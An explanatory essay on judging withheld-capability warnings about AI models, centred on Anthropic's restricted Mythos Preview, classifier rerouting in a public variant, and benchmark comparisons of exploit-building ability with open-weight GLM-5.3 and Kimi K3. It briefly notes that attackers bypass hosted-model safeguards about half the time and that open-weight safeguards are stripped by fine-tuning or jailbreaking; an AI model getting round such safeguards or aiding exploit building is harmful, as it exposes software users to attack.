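# Competitor and open-weight releases as tests of warnings about withheld AI models

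## Why a warning about a withheld model is hard to check

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models usually release them to the public soon after finishing them. Sometimes a developer instead withholds a model, or blocks one of its abilities, and says that release would cause a particular kind of harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks. Such a statement is a withheld-capability warning. These warnings are hard to check because nobody can observe whether release would have caused the harm while the model stays withheld.

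After one developer withholds a model, another may release one with roughly the same ability. Such a comparable release lets outsiders look for the harm the warning described. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August, the release of GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model, gave outsiders a model to compare with it. How much outsiders can learn depends on the kind of withholding and the kind of release that follows.

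### Ways of holding a model back

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the researcher Solaiman's scale of model release, which runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access and downloadable models to fully open. Each step towards openness reduces the developer's control.

The most restrictive option is to let nobody outside the company use the model. A developer may instead admit only selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It decided against general availability and, through *Project Glasswing*, gave the model to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 further organisations so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, as OpenAI did with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2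 to Claude Mythos* describes that history.

A developer can also release a model but block one of its capabilities, which is harder to notice than withholding the whole model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity restrictions lifted. The public received Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. The classifiers also look for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involve any such substitution. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains the rerouting, but its headline alone could suggest that the public now had what Anthropic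 had warned about in April. A summer without major incidents after Fable 5's release would be weak evidence about the April warning, because the classifiers kept the public from using the model's hacking ability.

Safeguards include classifiers, refusals, monitoring and rules about who gets access. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep adjusting them and can cut off a user. It loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that fix its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further) or jailbreaking (wording requests to defeat the rules). Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. The International AI Safety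 Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. It also put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a withheld ability may well appear in a downloadable model before long.

### The outcomes nobody observes

Suppose, for simplicity, that releasing a model either would or would not cause the feared harm, and that the developer either warns about the model and withholds it or judges it safe and releases it. This gives four possibilities.

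| | Release would cause the harm | Release would not cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer warns and withholds** | Correct warning: outsiders see no harm | False alarm: outsiders see no harm |
| **Developer judges the model safe and releases it** | Missed danger: the harm occurs, and outsiders may observe it | Correct release: no harm occurs |

When a developer withholds a model, a correct warning and a false alarm look the same from outside. A missed danger tends to come to light after release, though sometimes slowly. Any list of known mistakes will therefore contain missed dangers and very few false alarms, however common false alarms really are. A developer could warn about every model it built and withhold them all without anyone being able to point to an error. A developer whose warning was right also has no way to prove it.

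The table simplifies real cases. Harm varies in degree, and a developer may warn about a model but release it anyway, in which case people can observe the outcome. Giving selected partners access also provides some evidence, but only about how those partners use the model, and they are unlikely to be the people the warning is about.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them before trial. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because judges chose them, partly on impressions that aren't recorded in the file. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

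D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into a problem of missing outcomes while advising a company that made small loans. He wanted to compare an AI system with the company's loan officers. He could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that the AI would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that officers had refused and the AI would have made. A bad loan hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant who cannot show that they would have repaid. Similarly, the public bears much of the harm from a missed danger in an AI model, and would-be users bear much of the harm from a false alarm.

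It is possible to say exactly how much remains unknown. D’Amour was commenting on Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), whose *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* derives limits on what such records can establish. Count each bad loan as a cost of 1 and each wrongful refusal as a cost of ℓ. With one set of loan officers and no further information about the applicants, the range of possible differences in average cost between the officers and the AI has a width of

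(1 + ℓ) × Pr(officer refuses and AI would lend).

Suppose the officers refuse 40 applicants out of 100, the AI would have lent to 15 of those 40, the two agree on everyone else, and ℓ is 1. The AI could make anywhere from 15 fewer mistakes than the officers, if all 15 would have repaid, to 15 more, if all 15 would have defaulted. Better records on the 60 approved borrowers would not narrow that range. A dispute over one withheld model is the extreme case, because the developer refused to release it, its critic would have released it, and their entire disagreement is about an outcome nobody observed.

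Decisions made by others can partly solve this problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, so a lenient judge's decisions reveal outcomes for defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. A rival developer that releases a comparable model is like the lenient judge. The parallel is imperfect, partly because courts handle thousands of defendants, whereas only a handful of AI models are near the frontier at any time. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues also assumes that the decision in one case does not affect outcomes in the others, which fits AI releases poorly. Once attackers can download one capable hacking model, a second adds less to what they can do, and defenders who heeded the first warning may already have fixed the flaws it would exploit.

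### What a comparable release supplies

Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with missing outcomes partly by randomising which human decision-makers see the AI's advice. Nobody will choose at random which dangerous models to release, so the remaining option is a natural experiment. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define this as an event or process outside a researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure.

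In 2018 the Scottish government set a minimum price for each unit of alcohol, while England had no such policy. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries, before and after the change. They wanted to know how Scotland would have fared without the minimum price. The English trend helped them estimate this counterfactual, the course of events that did not happen. The Scottish figures from before 2018 gave them a baseline, the level and trend to expect if nothing changed. A Scottish health campaign that began in the same month would be a confound, meaning another difference that could account for the result. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of these methods, names selective exposure as a central worry, meaning that the groups that encounter a change often differ from the rest in ways that already affect their health.

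The counterfactual for a withheld AI model is what would have happened if the developer had released it at the time of the warning. When a comparable model is released, outsiders can examine what happens after real users get access to it. But it is a different model, released months later with different safeguards and perhaps different users. Any of these differences could change how much damage the same ability does, and so confound the comparison.

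An open-weight release also leaves no large unexposed population to compare with, because people in almost any country can download the model on the day it appears. Craig and colleagues' definition allows for degrees of exposure, so an investigator can look for organisations or types of attack that the model should affect more than others. Without such a contrast, the investigator can only compare before with after, and anything else that changed in the same weeks can spoil the comparison.

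### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide is a case in which the withheld product and the released product were the same. It went on sale in West Germany on 1 October 1957 (Geraghty, 2001, *Protecting the Public*). Firms later marketed it in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. She refused approval because the evidence was inadequate, and the drug never reached the American market (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*).

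The harm from thalidomide became apparent abroad, and only after years. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts the number of children born with severe malformations at over 10,000. Two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, established the cause in 1961. Before then, a Merrell representative had told Kelsey that any problem in pregnancy would already have been noticed because so many people took the drug. European doctors had noticed more malformed babies but had not yet connected them with thalidomide.

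In her memoir, which the FDA has published, Kelsey recalled first objecting that the company's clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about painful nerve damage in long-term users of thalidomide, which led her to ask about pregnancy. Geraghty traces that concern further back, to experiments on rabbits in 1942. Even then she did not have missing limbs in mind, and she admitted that the news from Germany surprised her. Someone who checked her doubts by counting only cases of nerve damage would have missed the larger disaster.

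H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, misread the comparison between countries. He wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen a similar rise in deformities, and only one, in Cincinnati, reported any. Weicker believed Americans could buy thalidomide, so he took the near-absence of American cases as a sign that the drug was not to blame. In fact thalidomide was not on sale there, which made the same replies evidence against the drug.

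Some Americans did take thalidomide, however. Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and nearly 20,000 patients took them. The FDA found 17 affected children. Geraghty attributes all 17 cases to the trials, while Kelsey recalled that in about half of them the drug had come from overseas. Either way, the drug was only partly withheld in the United States, just as an AI model is only partly withheld when some fifty organisations are using it.

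### Three separate questions

Kelsey made a good decision without predicting the harm that vindicated it. People often blur such distinctions when they argue about AI warnings, so it helps to ask separately whether the model had the claimed capability, whether releasing it would have caused harm, and whether withholding it was the right decision.

Testers can check whether a model has the claimed capability without releasing the model. The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. A rival's model can show that such an ability is possible, but not that the withheld model had it.

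Whether releasing a withheld model would have caused harm depends on the model, but also on whether attackers would have used it, what tools they already had, and how fast defenders would have repaired their systems. Laboratory tests cannot settle those last three questions, and the release of a comparable model is most useful as evidence about them.

Deciding whether to withhold a model also involves comparing how long this would delay attackers and defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups wait for an adequate substitute when a developer restricts its model. In its illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders wait 1.43. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of still having no substitute after one year is e^(−0.95), or about 39%, for the attackers and e^(−0.70),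 or about 50%, for the defenders. Immediate release would then add more expected capability for the defenders than for the attackers, provided that both groups find the model equally useful.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each comes out best under some assumptions, and he does not conclude that developers should release. Opportunistic attackers, who are unlikely to get a substitute, would gain almost the whole capability at once, and nobody can take back downloaded weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models Anthropic's choice over Mythos Preview by comparing public release with early release to defenders alone, which leaves attackers one model generation behind. In its analysis, welfare depends on the gap between the capabilities available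 to attackers and defenders, not on how capable the newest model is.

Withholding a model can be a mistake even if the warning about it is accurate, because determined attackers may soon get an equivalent while most defenders do not. A developer can also be right to wait, given the evidence it had, even if the warning turns out to be a false alarm. Apart from any harm that follows a comparable release, its date shows how long the restriction kept the capability out of general reach.

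## Turning the warning into claims that could prove false

A comparable release can count against a warning only if somebody has specified what the warning predicted. They should do this before looking at what happened, because afterwards a critic can raise the standard until no event would confirm the warning, and a defender can lower it until almost any incident would.

A testable prediction has to specify who would do the harm, by what means, to whom, how much, by when, and under what conditions. "AI will make hacking worse" specifies almost none of these. A testable version would be: "Within six months of the release of a downloadable model that can write working exploits, criminals will use unpatched software flaws to break into twice as many hospitals as in the same months a year earlier." Someone could count the hospitals and find that this was wrong.

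Even careful people often give partial answers. In a September 2026 post under *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that the number of software flaws found would keep rising and then fall, but added that nobody knew how high it would go or how soon it would turn. Without a number or a date, the forecast can't be proved false while the count keeps rising, because the fall could still come later.

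### What Anthropic wrote

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published three documents: its announcement of Project Glasswing, a technical post by its security researchers, and a system card, which is a developer's report on its tests of a model. In the best-known passage, from the announcement, Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. It added, "The fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe."

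A less quoted passage further down is more specific. Anthropic wrote that important software already contains many flaws, and that people could use these abilities to attack it if nothing restrained them. Attacks "of all kinds" could then become "much more frequent and destructive". Applying the six questions to the announcement gives the following answers.

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
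| Who? | People not committed to safe use, and adversaries of the United States and its allies |
| By what means? | Exploiting existing flaws in important software |
| To whom? | Economies, public safety and national security, all of which rely on that software |
| How much? | "Severe"; "much more frequent and destructive" |
| By when? | The capability will spread before long; no date for the harm |
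| Under what conditions? | The capability spreads "without the necessary safeguards" |

The answers are weakest on amount and date, which a check needs most. Anthropic gave one figure that might serve as a baseline, a worldwide cybercrime cost of perhaps $500 billion a year, but called that cost challenging to estimate. A 20% increase would be $100 billion, which could easily fall within the uncertainty of the original estimate.

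Anthropic warned about the spread of "such capabilities" through any developer's model, not only through the release of Mythos Preview. This makes the warning easier to check in one respect, because if a rival publishes a model with those capabilities and no effective safeguards, the event Anthropic described has happened.

The technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), predicts that powerful models will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In the short term, it says, attackers could have the advantage "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models", and the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". A secure internet in 2030 would therefore not disprove the short-term warning, and a rise in attacks after a release would not be enough to confirm it, because turmoil might follow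 even a careful release.

Carlini and colleagues also told security teams to prepare for "a matching rise in incidents" as models uncovered more flaws. When someone publishes a flaw, attackers can try to use it before everyone has installed the fix. So part of the expected rise would come from flaws that defenders themselves found, including those found with the withheld model.

### Why "could be severe" cannot fail

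The word "could" commits Anthropic only to the claim that severe harm is possible, which no number of months without such harm can disprove. "Severe" also has no agreed threshold, so a supporter of the warning can cite almost any large attack as confirmation.

Reading "could" as a probability helps to show how little a quiet period would prove. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the warning was sound, in which case release brings severe harm with probability p, and that it was baseless, in which case release brings none. A comparable model comes out and no severe harm follows. The reader's confidence that the warning was sound should then fall from 50% to

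(1 − p) / (2 − p).

Confidence drops to about 9% if "could" meant a 90% chance, but only to about 47% if it meant a 10% chance. Anthropic gave no probability, so we can't tell how far a quiet autumn should lower confidence.

Critics are tempted to replace the warning with a prediction that could prove false. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, did this in early October 2026. His post *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) recounts that he had described the April announcement as presenting a cyber weapon that would have caused "mass societal destabilization" in the wrong hands, and had judged this wrong. Outsiders could look for mass destabilisation, but Anthropic had not predicted it, and its absence would not show whether attacks had become much more frequent and destructive.

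Anthropic does use the word "catastrophic", but not in a passage that would help a critic. Its *System Card* (2026) concludes that "catastrophic risks remain low". That conclusion covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks, so it does not deny the whole warning. A footnote explains that the policy behind these categories did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

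Later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on a partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These claims describe how bad one successful attack would be, but not how much likelier such an attack becomes once a capable model is in circulation.

### What others said at the time

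Some commentators were blunter than Anthropic. Two days after the announcement, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded the episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). He called Mythos Preview the first AI model that would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile state hackers got hold of it. He explained Anthropic's decision by saying that release "would just cause too much harm", where Anthropic had said "could".

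The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the same change, but he also described a mechanism. He wrote in *Claude Mythos* that giving the model to "anyone with a credit card" would supply attackers with zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software. These exploits use flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. "It would be chaos," he concluded, and he contrasted this with the "amorphous fear" that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2. Investigators can look for a supply of zero-day exploits, but chaos has no threshold they could use to test the prediction.

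Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, came closer to a testable wording. In *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (2026), he explained "Vulnpocalypse", a term colleagues had been using for about six months, as the point at which language models find unknown flaws and write exploits for them faster than people can repair them. This definition compares two speeds that are in principle measurable.

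The sceptics mostly disputed something else. On 9 April, NewsX reported, Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, posted "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was replying to the security company AISLE, which had claimed, according to Telecomlive, that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport called a gain of sixteen percentage points on one measure "solid incremental progress", and cited a researcher who had observed that the attack on Firefox required certain security features to be switched off.

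These objections concern the claimed capability and leave open what attackers would do with it, but they have a consequence that outsiders can check. If attackers could already get the same results from cheap models, one more capable release should make little difference to the number of attacks. The announcement gave sceptics little to examine, and Schneier (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, noted that its lack of detail angered many observers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, proposed a fairer test, in which doubters would use other models to find new flaws of the same quality on a similar budget, without being pointed at the ones Anthropic had already described.

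Lambert was one of the few doubters to address harm directly. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that such a model would give the best attackers better tools, but said it "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager". His reason was that few people could afford to run it. He guessed, while warning readers not to rely on the figure, that a model of that size would need about a hundred high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day. He also asked people who feared open models to keep their fears "very specific".

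### Three claims, from mild to drastic

The April warning can be read as several claims of different severity, and each should be graded separately. The deadlines in the table below run from the day anyone can download the weights of a comparable model. Anthropic set no thresholds or deadlines, so those in the table are one reasonable choice among several.

| Claim | Observable sign | Threshold | Deadline | Wording behind it |
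|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of familiar kinds rise | Confirmed breaches, thefts and ransomware attacks, from a body that counted the same way before the release | 50% above what the earlier trend predicts, for three months running | 6 months | Anthropic: "much more frequent and destructive" |
| Criminals use newly found flaws and working exploits at scale | Flaws that investigators confirm criminals used before a repair existed, or within a week of it | Twice the number in the same six months a year earlier | 6 months | Anthropic on exploiting "the many existing flaws"; Mowshowitz on zero-day exploits |
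| Essential services fail | An attack, traced by investigators, that stops power, water, hospital care or payments | A million people for at least 24 hours | 12 months | Wiblin: "an actual disaster"; Anthropic on public safety |

The claim about familiar attacks is the one most firmly based on Anthropic's own text. "Much more frequent" must mean more than a few per cent, though a stricter reader might want a doubling instead of 50%. The frequency has to be compared with the earlier trend, because attacks may have been increasing anyway and Anthropic's researchers expected turbulence in any case. "Destructive" is harder to define. One enormous theft can account for most of a year's losses, so it is safer to report the money lost and the number of attacks separately.

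Evidence for the claim about exploits has to come from their use in attacks, not from the discovery of flaws. The number of published flaws rises when defenders search harder, and in September Schneier called the record number of fixes a good example of AI helping defenders. Even a working exploit takes further steps to become an attack. Lambert cites the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. A criminal would still have to set up such a page and get victims to visit it.

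The claim includes an extra week after a repair because Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to publicly known flaws that many users have not yet fixed. Mogull's definition excludes these because it covers only unknown flaws. The claim specifies criminals because Anthropic's worry was partly about newcomers. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

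The claim about essential services has the least support in Anthropic's announcement. The company named banks, medical records and power grids as things that depend on flawed software, but it did not predict that they would stop working. If this claim proves false, that counts mainly against Wiblin's warning of an "actual disaster", and even he made that conditional on criminals or hostile states having the model.

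Counting only events traced to an attack excludes accidents. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a halt to American flights among alarming events that include real break-ins, but a router upgrade caused the halt. The twelve-month deadline is based on Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* (2026), which describes a small conference in October where many people expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to twelve months. Several urged preparations for interruptions to power and water. They spoke after GLM-5.3 was released, so their forecast can help set a deadline but is not part of the April warning.

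One of these claims can be true even if another is false. An attack could shut down a power grid in a year when attacks overall declined, and ordinary ransomware attacks could surge without exploiting any new flaws.

Hindsight can also bias the thresholds, because anyone choosing them now already knows about the burst of newly disclosed flaws and reported hacks in October 2026. The best available remedy is to base the thresholds on figures that predate the release, report the result at several levels, such as 25%, 50% and 100% above trend, and tell readers if the verdict changes between levels.

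### Whose words to test

When Lambert published his October judgment, critics objected that nobody at the leading companies had promised a "true disaster". Lambert replied that the exact words matter less than "how people hear and internalize your information".

There are good reasons to hold critics to the exact text of a warning. Two people who check the same sentence can reach the same answer, but impressions differ. Wiblin lost sleep over the same announcement that LeCun dismissed. A critic who may choose among impressions will choose the most extreme one and will nearly always be able to refute it. The exact text also includes qualifications that critics should count. Anthropic's researchers wrote that defenders would come out ahead in the end, and it is unfair to grade them as though they had left that out.

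The first reason to test the impression is how governments responded. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* reported that finance ministers discussed Mythos at the International Monetary Fund and that the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders. Mowshowitz reported that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting. By July, the model had "completely scrambled American AI policy", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which also quoted the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that the United States now in effect required approval of frontier models before release.

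Few people outside the field will have considered the difference between "could" and "would". If a developer is held only to its literal words, it can cause a response on that scale with a claim that no event could prove false. The developer also chooses its examples, and if it mentions power grids and public safety, it can foresee what readers will imagine.

Still, an official's action is poor evidence of what the official believed. A regulator might rightly call an urgent meeting over a 5% chance of serious trouble in the banking system. Anyone testing the impression therefore has to document it from what people said. When Lambert went back and looked, he found Wiblin's "actual disaster", Anthropic's "could be severe" and Mowshowitz's "chaos", the last of which he thought more reasonable. None of the three amounts to mass societal destabilisation.

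The two positions suit different purposes. A judgment of whether Anthropic was right should rest on Anthropic's text, and should count it against the company that it gave no amount and no date. What officials said they expected is the better basis for judging whether governments responded sensibly. The two should be kept separate because neither Anthropic nor the officials made the combined prediction.

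Sceptics' claims also need to be specific enough to prove false. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos leaked in April, and later conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant. He had also expected such a leak to cause a clear increase in security incidents. Since he and Anthropic both predicted a rise in familiar attacks, such a rise cannot settle the argument between them. The claims about exploits and essential services come closer to settling it.

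### "If released before defenders are ready"

Much of the April warning was conditional. Mowshowitz wrote that the model was too dangerous for general use until the most important software was "in a much stronger state". Lambert, summarising the argument he opposed, described a fear that digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open-weight version. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to start securing important systems before similar models became broadly available.

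The prediction is that serious harm will follow if such a model spreads before defenders are ready. GLM-5.3 appeared four months after the warning, and Anthropic's partners had spent those months looking for flaws to repair. If defenders were ready by then, an autumn without serious harm did not test the prediction, because its condition was not met. Serious harm would be more informative, because if a comparable model did great damage to defenders who had been given time to prepare, it would probably have done at least as much in April.

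Whenever nothing happens, the person who gave the warning can say that defenders must have been ready. Anthropic has less room to use that excuse, because it wrote in April that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", which implies that defenders were not ready in August.

It is better to define readiness in advance and measure it on the day of the release. One measure is the share of the serious flaws found by Mythos Preview that software makers have fully repaired, which Carlini and colleagues put at under 1% on 7 April. They promised to publish the details of each flaw discussed in their post within 135 days of reporting it, which means by 20 August for any reported by 7 April. The other measure is the share of machines on which users have installed the repairs, since an unrepaired machine becomes easier to attack once the details of its flaw are public.

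## Checking that the released model can do what the withheld one could

A comparable release tests a warning only if the released model has the ability the warning was about. Two models can be nearly equal in mathematics and general knowledge but far apart in hacking, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. CAISI ran it and Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and scored each as a percentage.

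| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics for schools | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | 57.2 |

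GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on mathematics and science, but little more than a third as much on ExploitBench, the benchmark closest to the April warning. Comparing the models only on mathematics or science would have led someone in June to conclude wrongly that the public now had a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed a leap both in finding flaws and in building exploits for them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its internal tests, Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Triggering a flaw proves that it exists, but often only crashes the program, and an attacker who wants control still has to get past the software's other defences. Every model in the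 paper's comparison could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break through the V8 sandbox, a barrier meant to stop a flaw in the JavaScript engine from spreading further into the browser.

Several claims that other models had caught up were about spotting flaws, which is easier than exploiting them. AISLE based its April claim about cheap models on evidence that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Recognising a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it unaided, and neither produces an exploit. In June AISLE said its own AI system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, as reported in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that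 GLM-5.2 had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding". That could be true and consistent with CAISI's scores, because ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and asks it to build the exploit.

The claims about bug-finding may even have been right, since Mythos Preview's lead there is uncertain. Epoch AI found that serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than older tools. In exploit building, however, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

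Some benchmarks can't separate strong models from weaker ones because both score near the maximum. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can crash a program given the description of a known flaw, is now one of them. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a model card from Z.ai, reports CyberGym scores of 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but ExploitBench scores of 24.4 and 76.5 for the same two models.

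Benchmarks of this kind misled people who treated GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model from April, as the comparable release. They argued that it equalled Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI found that the models appeared to match because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. CAISI later scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7 on ExploitBench, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is therefore poor evidence about the April warning, even without considering the model's safeguards.

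### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with downloadable weights to follow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. But the benchmark awards partial credit, and Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models achieved it on about 20. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 improved on earlier open models but lacked Mythos Preview's distinguishing ability to complete exploits.

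GLM-5.3 came much closer to matching Mythos Preview. In late September, Anthropic's researchers published a comparison, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

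Testers report ExploitBench results in at least three ways. CAISI gives the percentage of 16 steps towards a full exploit that a model completes, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Cheng and colleagues counted the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited at least once over several tries, which came to 21 of 41, or 51%. The September comparison gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was 14% for Mythos Preview. Comparing GLM-5.3's 12% of attempts with Mythos Preview's 51% of flaws would wrongly suggest a huge gap, since the two models' shares of successful attempts were 12% and 14%.

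Counted the same way, the success rates were 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. Some of that could be luck. If all 820 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +6 points, where a positive number means that Mythos Preview is better. The data are compatible with no difference. They are also compatible with a success rate for Mythos Preview half as high again as GLM-5.3's.

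But the attempts were not independent. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so 410 attempts presumably means ten at each. Fifty successes could come from five flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited every time, or from forty that it exploited once or twice each. If a model always succeeds on some flaws and always fails on the rest, repeated attempts add no information, and the test effectively has 41 observations per model. An interval based on 410 attempts then understates the uncertainty about how the models would do on other flaws of this kind.

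It helps somewhat that both models faced the same flaws, because a difficult flaw tends to lower both scores. Suppose each model makes m attempts per flaw, a share ρ of the variation in its results comes from differences between flaws, and the two models' success rates on the flaws have a correlation of r. The variance of the difference between the models is then larger than the simple calculation implies by a factor of

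1 + ρ × [m(1 − r) − 1].

With ten attempts, this factor is above 1 unless r reaches 0.9, which would mean that the models succeed and fail on almost exactly the same flaws. If ρ and r are both 0.5, the factor is 3, so the interval becomes √3 times as wide and runs from about −6 to +9 points. These values of ρ and r are illustrative, but anyone with the results for each flaw could calculate the real ones.

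An interval that contains zero does not prove that two models match, because a very small test would produce such an interval for almost any pair. Whoever runs the check should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and call the models matched only if the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five points either way, the ExploitBench comparison would narrowly fail even on the simple calculation.

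Anthropic's other comparison used 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark. The aim was a full control-flow hijack, which means taking full control of the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February, succeeded on none. With so few successes, even the gap between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, GLM-5.3 would still get all four successes about 6% of the time.

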